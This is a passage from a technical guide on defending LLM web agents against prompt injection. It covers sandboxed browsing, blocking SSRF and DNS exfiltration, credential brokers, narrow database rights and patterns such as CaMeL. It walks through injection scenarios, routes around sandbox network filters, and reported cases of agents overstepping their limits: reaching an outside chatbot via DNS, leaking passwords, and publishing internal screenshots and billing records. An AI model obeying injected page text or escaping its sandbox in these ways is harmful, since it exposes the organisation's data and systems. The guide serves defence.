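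A managed browser can also give a false sense of safety, because it sandboxes only the browser. The program that calls the model and controls the browser may still run on an ordinary company server. A hijacked model acts through that program's tools, so the program is part of the browsing process and needs the same restricted identity as the browser.

### Which addresses the process may reach

The browsing process needs access to the public internet, but it should not be able to reach any address available only from inside the company. These include the private ranges for internal machines, such as addresses beginning with 10 or 192.168, and the machine's own loopback address, which its programs use to communicate with each other. They also include the metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254.

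Without such a rule, the bolt supplier doesn't need a stolen password to see inside the company. It can put a notice to importers on its page saying that the full price list has moved, and give the address of an internal administration page. The agent then fetches the internal page and brings its contents into the model's context. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets somebody else's program to send a request that the attacker could not usefully send from outside.

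A filter that examines only the written address is easy to evade. The owner of a domain can point any name in it to any numerical address, including a private one. The bolt supplier could create an ordinary-looking name on its own site that leads to the company's database server. The filter therefore has to examine the numerical address that DNS, the internet's directory of names, returns.

An attacker can also get past an address filter through DNS rebinding, in which the domain's owner returns a public address when the filter looks up the name and a private one a moment later, when the browser connects. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source sandbox that prevents this by resolving each name once and connecting to the address it checked. The sandbox also converts private addresses written in newer IPv6 notation back to their usual form before checking them, and blocks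 connections to the host machine's own addresses.

A web server can also answer a request with a redirect to another address, which browsers follow automatically. If the filter checked only the first address, the supplier's server could pass the check and then redirect the agent to the metadata service. The filter therefore needs to check the address of every redirect, and of every image, script or embedded frame that a page loads.

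These checks belong in a component outside the sandbox, because a hijacked process could disable or bypass checks that ran inside it. This is usually a proxy, a program that makes connections on another program's behalf. Anthropic recommends giving the container no network and connecting it to a proxy on the host through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. When the browser follows a redirect, it has to send the proxy a new request, so the proxy checks the new address without a special rule. A fetching tool that runs outside the sandbox and follows redirects itself would need to repeat the check in its own code.

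Some programs ignore the environment variable that tells them to use the proxy, so setting it is not enough. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, whose built-in fetch function connects directly by default. If the sandbox has no route out except through the proxy, such a program fails to connect instead of bypassing the proxy's check. A company that runs its containers in the cloud can get a similar result with a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

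DNS needs the same treatment. The proxy should look up names in the public directory, not the company's internal one, so that a hijacked process can't discover the names of internal machines. Lookups can also carry data out, because a request to resolve a name, including any text the sender has put in it, normally reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. BeyondTrust (2026) found that a "sandbox" mode in AWS's code-running service, which AWS had advertised as complete isolation, still let DNS queries out. AWS has since closed this route. Ghosh cites a case without an attacker, which OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS because its network filter did not cover DNS. In Ghosh's design, the sandbox has no network card and cannot make DNS queries; the proxy resolves every name.

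Blocking private addresses doesn't protect the administration pages that some companies put on the public internet and open only to visitors from the office's address. Such a page would admit a browsing process that used the office connection, just as OpenSSH's unprivileged child process could exploit its machine's address. The company should therefore route browsing traffic through a public address that none of its systems trust.

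Ghosh's software is a first version, and the evidence that it works comes from the project's own tests. All 13 end-to-end checks passed, including one that tried to reach the metadata address. An organisation can build the same network rules without it, using ordinary proxies and firewalls.

### Why a list of allowed sites is not enough

The price agent reads only 40 sites, so the company could set the proxy to block all others. This is worth doing because it would stop a hijacked process from sending data to arbitrary servers. But the bolt supplier owns one of the 40 sites, and an agent under the supplier's control can include stolen text in an ordinary request to that site. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any allowed domain. Ghosh notes that his system controls which hosts an agent may contact but does not evaluate what the agent sends them.

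A list of permitted sites can also allow more than it seems to, as the default one in Google's Antigravity did. Some permitted services fetch pages or files for their users and so can pass data on to others. Ghosh's example is a public service that downloads software packages for programmers. A proxy that doesn't decrypt encrypted connections also relies on the host name the client supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to name a permitted site while reaching another behind the same provider.

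When a task needs the open web, the company can't list the allowed sites in advance. If it asks an agent to search for new suppliers, for example, the useful pages are on sites it has never heard of. Ghosh holds a connection to an unlisted site for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to approve it. That could suit a developer at a desk, but nobody is there to answer during a nightly run, and a person can tell little from a site's name about whether it is safe.

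The company could instead restrict the kinds of requests the process may send. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to web requests, because individual clicks and keystrokes reveal too little about what the agent is doing. On many sites, a rule against submitting forms would stop a hijacked price agent from posting spam or placing orders, but the agent could still be used to steal data through an ordinary page request.

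The company therefore has to assume that anything inside the browsing process can leak. Before putting data there, it should consider what would happen if a supplier or competitor read it. By that standard, the existing price table, customer records and production logs have to stay out, even if the agent would do its job slightly better with them.

### Confidential tasks and search queries

The browsing process needs to know its task, though passwords and records can stay outside it. For the supplier job, most of the task is harmless if leaked, since a supplier already knows its own address and products, but the full list of 40 suppliers might interest a competitor. If the company uses a separate sandbox for each supplier, each sandbox can hold only that supplier's address and the products the company wants from it.

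A developer might also ask the agent to flag any price more than 5% above what the company pays now. This would put the company's current prices in the agent's context, where a hostile page could get the agent to reveal them. The browsing process should only report the prices it finds, and the production process, which already has the current prices, can compare them.

Search queries are harder to protect because the agent sends them outside even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the company is thinking of replacing its bolt supplier and asks an agent to find other makers of an unusual bolt. The search engine's operator receives the query, and the sites the agent visits can see which products it looks at. Both get this information without planting an injection, and the network rules don't prevent it because the process is meant to contact both.

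An employee can make the first query less revealing by removing names, quantities and reasons. For example, the agent might search for makers of stainless steel bolts in general, while someone on the production side picks out those that make the unusual part. This takes more page visits and may miss a specialist firm. Follow-up queries can still reveal the removed details, because the model writes them from everything in its context. If the task description explains that the company wants to drop a supplier, that reason may appear in a later search. Leaving the reason out of the context is more reliable than telling the model to keep it secret.

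Some queries can't be disguised. A company that is secretly considering buying a competitor cannot research it without using its name. Someone has to decide whether the search is worth the disclosure, just as they would if an employee were doing it by hand. They might add the names of other companies to hide the real one, but this gives weak protection if the agent spends most of its time on one company.

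### The model API key

The browsing process has to call a language model, and commercial providers require an API key for each call. If the key is an environment variable inside the sandbox, a hijacked agent can send it to an attacker, who can use it from elsewhere at the company's expense. Depending on the provider and the key's permissions, the attacker might also be able to read files or records stored in the same account.

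The process needs the result of the call, however, not the key, so a separate proxy can hold the key and act as a simple credential broker. GitHub keeps its model keys in such a proxy and configures its agents to send their model requests there. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request. Anthropic recommends the same arrangement, and its coding agent has a setting for the proxy's address. In Ghosh's system, the process holds a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to the host the key is meant for.

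A hijacked process can still call the model through the proxy for as long as it runs, so the company should limit how much the process can spend and which models it can use. The key should also belong to a project with no stored files or other confidential material. Then the most an attacker can gain is some free use of a model, which ends when the company destroys the sandbox.

### Agents installed on a user's own computer

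Many people instead install a program such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on their own computer and let it use their files, browser and messaging accounts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that the components of such an agent, from the code that builds prompts to the code that checks permissions, all run with the full rights of the user who starts it, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one from affecting the others.

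Zhang and colleagues examined OpenClaw's source code rather than its model. They collected the 602 security advisories the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable code. Of these 446, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The set includes 77 cases in which a caller could bypass an authorization check, 31 in which a program could reach files outside its permitted directory, 30 in which an attacker could insert shell commands, and 20 of SSRF, which the browsing process's network rules are meant to contain.

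Most of these are familiar software faults, and some don't require the model to make a mistake. For example, in one advisory the program put a web address for the messaging service Telegram into an error message. Better resistance to prompt injection would not fix such faults. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit them even if the model refuses every dangerous instruction.

The researchers also tested whether automatic code scanners could find the faults. Using the 229 advisories published before April, they wrote new rules for two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tried them on the 217 later ones. The share of advisories detected rose from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL. The scoring was generous, because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that developers later changed to fix the fault, even if it flagged the wrong line.

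The two scanners with the new rules each produced more than 3,400 warnings on OpenClaw's current code. One reviewer checked a sample of 50 warnings and judged six (12%) correct. A company could use the rules to guide a manual review, but it couldn't rely on them to show that an agent was safe to run with an employee's full rights.

The audit covers only previously published faults in OpenClaw. A popular project attracts more scrutiny, so the number of faults does not show that OpenClaw is less safe than its rivals. Zhang and colleagues expect similar weaknesses in other local agents because those agents have similar components, but the researchers have not tested this.

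Sandboxes for such agents are widely available, but *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents don't run one. Sandboxes also differ in how much they enclose. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, an agent called IronClaw runs tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a separate tool server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which avoids most such gaps. A company that wanted to use OpenClaw for the supplier job could likewise install all of it inside the browsing process's virtual machine, with none of an employee's files or accounts. An attacker who exploited a fault in OpenClaw's code would then get access only to that machine and one supplier's public prices.

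## Hiding a credential and withholding the right to act

A credential broker is a trusted service that adds a password or key to an agent's outgoing requests, so that the agent never holds it. The proxy that adds the browsing process's model key is a simple example. A broker would stop a web page from stealing the naive price agent's database password, but it wouldn't make the agent safe, although some developers conclude that it would. The bolt supplier wants its rival's price to rise, and an agent that can ask a broker to change prices can still raise it without seeing the password.

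Hiding a credential prevents a thief from copying it and using it elsewhere. Withholding the right to act prevents a process from getting the action done, either directly or by asking another program. The production process has to change prices, so the company can hide its credential but can't withhold the right. The browsing process never needs to change prices, so the company should withhold the right.

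### Secrets leak without an attacker

A broker is useful partly because agents expose credentials during ordinary work. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that read entire configuration files across 10 sessions and leaked production passwords. No attacker was involved when an assistant couldn't find its configuration file and read all the computer's environment variables, which contained live passwords.

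Approval prompts can also leave secrets in files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a terminal command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found public copies of this file in 103,617 code repositories. About 2% of these repositories exposed secrets, 2,539 in all, including a production database password and the owner password of a medical records database. Common scanning tools missed many of these secrets because the tools look for the formats of known keys, and a database password can be an ordinary word.

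GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, counted about 29 million secrets leaked on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. According to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*, about 3.2% of the commits (saved changes to code) made with Claude Code contained a secret, twice the usual rate. The people who use Claude Code may be less experienced, which could explain the difference. A scanner's count includes secrets that no longer work.

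*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) explains why such leaks are hard to clean up. A key pasted into a prompt can end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, code it writes and error messages. Many of these systems are designed to keep and retrieve text, so deleting the original message doesn't remove the other copies. Keeping the key out of the agent's context and process prevents most of these copies from being made.

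### One request through a broker

ZenML's *Credential Proxy* is a tutorial with a small working example in which an agent looks up a fact in a private wiki. The wiki answers only requests that carry a valid token. The agent and the broker run in separate containers.

The agent runs a command that requests a page from the wiki, without a token. Its container's settings route the request to the broker, which looks up the destination in its list of hosts and credentials. The wiki is on the list, so the broker adds the token to the request as a header and forwards the request. The wiki checks the token and returns the page, which the broker passes to the agent. If someone prints the agent container's environment variables during this exchange, the wiki token is not among them.

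A service might repeat the header in its reply, for example in an error message, so the broker has to search the reply for the credential and remove it. The broker in *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) does this.

A proxy can't add a header to encrypted traffic that it merely passes on. Anthropic describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt each request and encrypt it again, which requires the agent's container to trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can call a custom tool that runs outside its container and makes the authenticated request. A custom tool is simpler for a single service and gives the developer a natural place to restrict what the agent may ask for.

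A broker does little good if the agent can find the same credential elsewhere. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a draft submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, Hartman (2026) says the agent must have no network route to the credential store and no permission to read it. He also recommends blocking direct connections to the services behind the broker, since a hijacked agent won't use the proxy voluntarily.

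The broker becomes an attractive target because it collects credentials in one place. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for several model providers. Attackers put credential-stealing code into published versions of the software. He estimates the wider campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials. The price company should therefore give the browsing process its own broker, which holds only the model key.

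### The Corvic experiments

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. For each outside service, the vault stores a connector that records the service's address, the credential and how to attach it. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier.

On 27 September 2026 Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox. One used a connector to GitHub and the other a connector to FRED, a public source of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand and scored 16 probes in seven areas:

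- five on whether the vault attached the credential only for the declared service;
- two on the process's environment variables;
- two on files in the sandbox;
- two on disclosure to unrelated sites;
- two on whether the calling code could see the credential;
- two on the cloud metadata endpoints;
- one on whether an authorised call worked.

All 16 gave the expected security result. In the GitHub experiment, the code requested the logged-in user's details without an authorisation header, and GitHub returned them, so the vault must have added the header after the request left the process. The successful request matters because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of the 12 usual locations for credential files existed.

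The researchers also called three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, including headers. None had received a credential. OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of authentication while the GitHub connector was attached, which suggests that the vault had not sent GitHub's credential there. Requests to the Google and Amazon metadata endpoints timed out after six seconds, so the endpoints were unreachable during the run. Kenney and colleagues note that a timeout doesn't prove the network is isolated.

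The FRED connector failed because someone had set the vault to send the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. No secret leaked, and the researchers scored this as a failure of function rather than security. The failure shows that storing credentials centrally doesn't ensure they are configured correctly. The GitHub experiment is therefore better evidence, because it is the only one in which the vault demonstrably held a working credential and withheld it from other sites.

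The tests were small and left out several likely attacks, including redirects, DNS rebinding and a declared service that turns hostile, and they didn't include a hijacked model. The probes checked whether credentials could be found from inside the sandbox, but not what an injected instruction could make an agent do with the connector.

Kenney and colleagues estimated the likelihood and impact of eight threats on scales from 1 to 5. They multiplied the two ratings for each threat, so the highest possible score is 25.

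| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Theft of a credential by sending it to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Discovery of a credential in the running process | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
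| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements about their own product, not measurements. They are still informative because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate what its product leaves unsolved. The two highest remaining scores are for over-privileged connectors and prompt injection. The vault doesn't narrow the rights a service grants, so "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority". Injection remains a threat because it targets the agent's choice of action, which the vault doesn't control.

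The drop from 25 to 12 for injection may overstate how much a vault protects the price agent. A vault helps against injections that try to steal a credential, but the bolt supplier's notice doesn't try to steal one. Kenney and colleagues suggest running a standard injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault, which would replace the estimate with a measurement.

### Database rights for the price table

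The company therefore has to narrow the rights behind the credential as well as hide it. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. In the supplier job, one production program reads the current prices to compare them with the new ones, and another writes the changes. If the database is PostgreSQL, a widely used system, and the table is called `sales.prices`, the company can grant the two accounts these rights:

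```sql
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO price_reader, price_writer;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO price_reader, price_writer;

GRANT SELECT (supplier_id, product_code, price)
  ON sales.prices TO price_reader;

GRANT SELECT (supplier_id, product_code), UPDATE (price)
  ON sales.prices TO price_writer;
```

The first two lines let both accounts connect to the database and refer to tables in its `sales` schema. The reader account can see three columns but can't change anything. The writer account can look up a row by supplier and product and change its price. It needs read permission on those two columns because PostgreSQL requires it for any column a statement uses to select rows.

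Neither account can add or delete rows, empty the table, or open the tables that hold orders and customer records. The browsing process has no database account. An employee has to add a row for each new product before the nightly job can record its price, but a fault in the job can't fill the table with invented products.

The accounts are limited to these grants only if they get no rights from elsewhere. Neither should own the table, because an owner can do anything with it. PostgreSQL also gives every account the rights of a built-in group called PUBLIC, which by default can run most functions. Some functions run with their author's rights instead of the caller's, so the company should check that none of them lets the accounts bypass the grants. The two programs also need separate operating system accounts, or one could read the other's password.

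### Short-lived tokens that work for one service

A database password usually works until someone changes it, whereas a token can expire by itself. Hartman describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access:

- The broker forwards each request and adds the real credential. The agent holds nothing worth stealing, but every request takes an extra step and fails if the broker is down.
- The broker uses the real credential to obtain a token that lasts seconds or minutes and gives that to the agent. This requires the service to issue such tokens, as Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and GitHub do.
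- The broker hands over the real credential and revokes it after the task. Hartman discourages this, because the credential stays valid indefinitely if the revocation fails.

Hartman prefers short-lived tokens, mainly because forwarding is slow and hard to scale. Forwarding would still suit the price company, because a job that updates a few hundred prices at night can tolerate the extra step. Hartman's draft is one person's proposal, not a formal standard.

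A token can also be tied to a cryptographic key, so that the service accepts it only with a fresh signature made with that key. Someone who copies only the token can't use it. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the process that signs with the key, because the process can sign whatever the attacker wants.

The company can limit where a token works as well as how long it lasts. OAuth is a family of standards for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for a narrower one.

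Suppose the company puts a small price service in front of its database, and the production process starts the night with a general company token. The process sends that token to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, and asks for a new one. It names the price service as the audience (the service where it will use the new token) and "write prices" as the scope (the permission it wants). The server checks who is asking and whether policy allows the request, then returns the new token. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts 60 seconds. The price service accepts it, and any other service that checks the audience rejects it.

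The process should request a separate token for each service, because a token's rights include every requested scope at every requested service. If the process requested one token for both the order service and the price service, intending to read orders and write prices, the token might also allow it to write orders.

Exchanging a token doesn't normally cancel the original. If the production process keeps its general token in memory, a thief can steal that instead of the narrow one. The broker should therefore hold the general token, make the exchange and pass only the narrow token to the process. The authorisation server should also require the broker to prove its own identity, because otherwise anyone who stole the general token could exchange it for others.

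Anthropic's engineers argue in *Scaling Managed Agents* that narrowing a token assumes something about what the model can't do with limited access, and that this assumption weakens as models improve. Instead of relying on narrow tokens, they moved tokens out of the sandbox where the model's code runs. Their argument is a good reason to hide even a narrow token, but it doesn't justify leaving a hidden token broad, because a more capable model can also do more with access through a broker.

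### Authorisation by fixed code

The `price_writer` account can still set every price in the table to zero. PostgreSQL's grants control which columns an account can change, but not by how much, so ordinary code has to check the amounts. This code belongs in the price service or the broker, where the model can't alter it.

The broker in ZenML's tutorial adds the token to any request to the wiki without checking whether it reads a page or deletes one. ZenML warns that this does not control which actions the agent may take. *CapSeal*'s broker first compares the request's method (such as reading or writing), host and path with the permission it has issued. It then limits the size of the request, rejects it if the agent has supplied its own authorisation header, and checks that the body has the expected fields and types. The broker sends the credential only if every check passes. Jin and colleagues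 argue that a general proxy would leave the agent free to redirect or reshape requests.

For the price service, the code could accept only a request to update one named product of one named supplier, with a body containing a single positive number. It could reject any price more than 20% away from the previous night's, and stop the run after an unusual number of changes. The code has to compare each new price with the previous night's rather than the current one. Otherwise, even with a 5% limit, an attacker could raise the price by 34% by sending six requests in a row.

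The code should ignore any explanation that comes with a request, because a hijacked model can write a convincing one, such as the bolt supplier's currency error. Hartman's design requires the agent to give a reason for each request, but only for investigators to read later; the component that makes the decision must not consider it. Hartman also wants the component that approves requests to have no access to credentials, and the component that issues credentials to have no say in approval, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't also control the other.

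Requests outside the limits can go to a person. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that a person sign a mandate listing what an agent may do, and approve sensitive actions individually on a phone or another device. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for deletions, transfers, bulk exports and changes to production. The price job can change hundreds of prices a night, so an approval rule makes sense there only for changes outside the limits.

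Fixed code can enforce a limit, but it can't verify that a price within the limit is correct. If the supplier's notice led an agent to raise the rival's prices by 15%, the change would pass every check above.

### Whether a broker makes separate processes unnecessary

Running two processes takes more resources than running one, and the company needs a broker anyway, so a developer could reasonably propose keeping a single price agent, with all its credentials in the broker and strict checks on each request.

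A broker is enough when misuse of the credential would do little harm. FRED's data are public, and its operator uses the key mainly to identify callers and limit their use. Suppose the company wants the browsing process to look up an inflation figure while it reads the suppliers' pages. If a broker holds the key and permits only read requests to FRED, a hijacked process could look up other public statistics and use up the company's allowance, but it couldn't change anything or learn anything private. A separate process for the lookup would therefore add work but almost no safety.

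The result is different if the same process has a connector that can write prices. The agent reads the bolt supplier's notice and asks the broker to raise the rival's price. The broker confirms that the destination is correct, adds the credential and forwards the request. The price service makes the change, even though the password stays secret. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same gap in OAuth, which confirms that a token is valid and has the right scope but doesn't stop hostile text from leading a correctly authenticated agent to the wrong target. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system with a broker beside each agent, and acknowledges that an attacker who compromises the agent gains access to the broker's interface, though not to the keys.

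Anthropic's arrangement for code repositories also hides the credential but leaves the agent able to act. The system sets up the repository's token when it creates the sandbox, and the agent can then upload code without handling the token. A hijacked agent could still upload harmful code to that repository.

Agents can misuse access they legitimately have even when no one hijacks them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs, which found the images in more than 900 repositories belonging to developers at over 300 organisations. Developers had asked agents to prove that visual changes to an application worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them put the screenshots in public repositories instead.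 At one manufacturer, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and posted billing records there. The agents already had the right to publish, so a broker that hid GitHub's credential from them but added it to every request would still have let them post the images.

A stricter broker might have blocked the creation of public repositories, and the price company could likewise tighten its checks until the agent could do very little harm. But even the strictest check lets through plausible false prices, and a model that has read 40 suppliers' pages still chooses which product to change.

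GitHub uses a broker and still keeps its agents from writing directly. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub divides each job into stages and restricts what the agent can write. According to GitHub's documentation, developers don't give the agent write permission. They declare a short list of permitted outputs, such as a comment on an issue, and separate code validates and cleans each output before it reaches the live repository.

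## Dividing the workflow into a browsing step and a production step

GitHub can keep its agents from writing directly because developers declare in advance what each job may produce. A company that wants to divide its own agent has to decide which steps go in each half. It can list every step of the task and mark whether the step reads untrusted content and whether it needs production rights. Steps that only read untrusted content go to the browsing process, steps that only need production rights go to the production process, and steps that do neither can go to either. A step that does both needs a redesign, because any process that ran it would be exposed to untrusted content while holding production rights.

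Each step has to be marked strictly for whether it reads untrusted content and whether it needs production rights. A model's summary of a web page is still untrusted content because it can repeat the page's instructions. A step that only reads private data still counts as needing production rights, since a process that can read customer records can also leak them.

### The supplier job

The naive price agent's work breaks down like this:

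| Step | Reads untrusted content | Needs production rights |
|---|---|---|
| Get the list of suppliers and wanted products | No | Yes |
| Fetch each supplier's page | Yes | No |
| Find the products and prices on the page | Yes | No |
| Match each product to a row in the price table | Yes | Yes |
| Decide whether the stored price should change | Yes | Yes |
| Write the new price | Yes | Yes |
| Report the night's changes to the buyers | Yes | Yes |

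The last four steps have both marks because the naive agent's model does them with the suppliers' pages in its context. These steps need only a few facts from the pages, so the company can redesign all four.

The naive agent matches products by reading a description such as "hex bolt, M8 × 40, zinc" and searching the company's catalogue for the closest entry. Instead, an employee can record the supplier's part number when the company adds a product. The production process sends these part numbers, which the supplier already knows, to the browsing process and receives each one back with a price. An ordinary lookup then finds the matching row. If a supplier renumbers its parts, the lookup fails and an employee has to correct the record, whereas the naive agent might have found the right product without help.

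Deciding whether to change a price can take judgement. The naive agent might notice that a low price is a one-week promotion and leave the table unchanged. The fixed code in the production process can't read the page, so the developer has to work out which facts the decision depends on and have the browsing process report each one, such as the date a price expires, in a separate field. The production code then compares the new price with the old one and applies the company's limits.

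The production program can write the new price by filling the supplier, part number and amount into a prepared SQL statement, so no model composes SQL. It can also produce the buyers' report from its own record of changes. The report will lack the suppliers' explanations, but a buyer who wants one can open the supplier's page.

After the redesign, the production process writes 40 short task files each night, 40 sandboxes each read one supplier's page, and the production process checks the results and updates the table. The production process needs no language model, and it accepts from each sandbox only the prices of the supplier whose page that sandbox read. The bolt supplier can still misstate its own prices, but it could do that anyway by publishing false prices on its page.

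### A fault in production

Other tasks are harder to divide. Suppose the program that writes the prices starts failing after an update to its database driver, the library that connects it to PostgreSQL. An engineer asks an agent to find the cause, using public documentation, and fix it.

| Step | Reads untrusted content | Needs production rights |
|---|---|---|
| Read the error logs and settings | Sometimes | Yes |
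| Write a search query | Sometimes | Yes |
| Read documentation, bug reports and forum posts | Yes | No |
| Work out which explanation fits the logs | Yes | Yes |
| Write the fix | Yes | Yes |
| Test the fix | Yes | No |
| Install the fix | Yes | Yes |

Logs can contain text written by strangers. If the web shop logs its customers' searches, for example, an attacker can type a prompt injection into the search box and wait for an agent to read the log. Ordinary code should therefore extract the error code and version numbers, and any model that reads the full log should not have permission to change anything.

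Search queries can also leak data, because an error message that an agent copies into a search engine may contain machine names or customer data. A fixed form with fields for the product, version and error code covers most searches, and the engineer can approve any other query.

The browsing process can return candidate causes in a fixed format, such as a setting's name and documented values, or the driver version that fixed a bug. The engineer or a model on the production side then checks the candidates against the logs without seeing the web pages. The fixed format will omit some useful context. For example, a forum post may explain that a setting matters only on busy servers, and the format may have no field for that.

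The production process can change a setting or a version number from these fields alone. But if the fix needs new code, the agent that read the web may have to write it, and the company then has to treat that code as untrusted. The agent can work in its sandbox on a copy of the affected files, provided the company accepts that these files may leak. A test machine without credentials runs the result, the engineer reviews it, and an ordinary program installs exactly the version she approved.

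Testing may not reveal a hostile change. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup guide that leads a coding agent to add a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits code. Adding a hook is a normal part of setting up a project, but when this one later runs, it tries to send the developer's private key to the attacker. The paper's monitoring system, also called KAIROS, keeps such a file in a temporary copy of the project until the agent's later actions show what the file does. The company can do something similar by running the whole workflow on the test machine and recording every attempted connection. The engineer's review is still necessary because code can behave differently in testing and in production.

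### Orders of control

After assigning each step to one side, the company has to choose which side starts and how often data crosses between them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that limit what untrusted text can trigger after an agent has read it. The patterns suit different orders of work, and most of them still let an injection change something.

The supplier job browses and then acts. Apart from the task files, data flows only from the browsing process to the production process. This is the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model processes each document (the map step) and a later step combines the results (the reduce step). The reduce step either uses no language model or accepts only results in a safe format, such as a number. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent searches a set of files for invoices and emails them to the accounts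 department. A hostile file can cause the agent to mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

How the reduce step combines results also matters. If the company set its own price from the lowest of 40 suppliers' prices, one false low price would determine the outcome, while using the median instead would limit the effect to a small change.

An agent can also plan before it browses and acts. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't add a tool call or change the recipient. The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a short program, which can contain conditions and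 loops. An injection can still change the values the program handles, which can affect which branch it takes.

The dual LLM pattern uses a privileged model, which has the tools and reads only trusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls proposing it in 2023. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a variable such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model receives only the variable's name and can have the program display or send the contents without reading them itself. An injection can therefore change the variable's value but can't give the privileged model instructions.

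The privileged model can call the quarantined model many times in this way, but diagnosing a fault takes a more open exchange, because the production side must use each answer to choose the next question. An attacker could write on a web page that the cause depends on the database server's address, and the production side might then put the address in its next query. A single free-text query could even reveal a whole password, but choosing from a fixed list of questions limits such leaks. If the production side asks five questions, each from a list of 16, there are 16⁵, or about a million, possible sequences. Even if an attacker controlled every choice, the questions could reveal a six-digit code but not a long random password.

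The remaining two patterns mostly concern the user's request. In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. For example, an employee could type "run the bolt supplier again" and the model would start the right job. Web pages can't influence the model because none of their text returns to it, though a hostile request could still select the wrong action. In the context-minimization pattern, the system deletes the request once the model has acted on it. A car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database query and delete the message before writing its reply. The model then doesn't see an instruction to offer a large discount when it writes the reply, though the message can still influence the query.

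### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a weakness in the dual LLM pattern, and Willison acknowledges it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting. The quarantined model reads the meeting notes to find Bob's address. If the notes contain an injection, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows the correct plan with the wrong address and sends the document to the attacker without detecting the error.

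Their system, CaMeL, which they published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines code-then-execute with checks on values. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For one bolt, the program might look like this:

```python
page = fetch_page("bolt supplier")
price = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the price of part B-440", page, output_type=float)
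set_price(supplier="bolt supplier", part="B-440", value=price)
```

A custom interpreter runs these lines in order. It fetches the page, gives it to the quarantined model and requires a number in return. The notice about the rival's bolts can't add a second `set_price` call, because the privileged model wrote the program before the interpreter fetched the page.

The interpreter also attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, though they differ from the tickets that Hardy described. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags, so `price` carries the tags of the bolt supplier's page.

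Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. For the price table, a policy could allow a value from the bolt supplier's page only in the bolt supplier's rows. For Bob's document, it could allow known addresses and ask the user about any others.

Like the fixed checks in a broker, CaMeL can't verify that a permitted value is true. An injection can also influence which of the planned branches the program takes. Researchers call this branch steering. For example, if the program records a price when the page describes it as final and otherwise emails a buyer, the page's wording determines which action it takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates such attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports that some vulnerabilities remain with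 additional defences.

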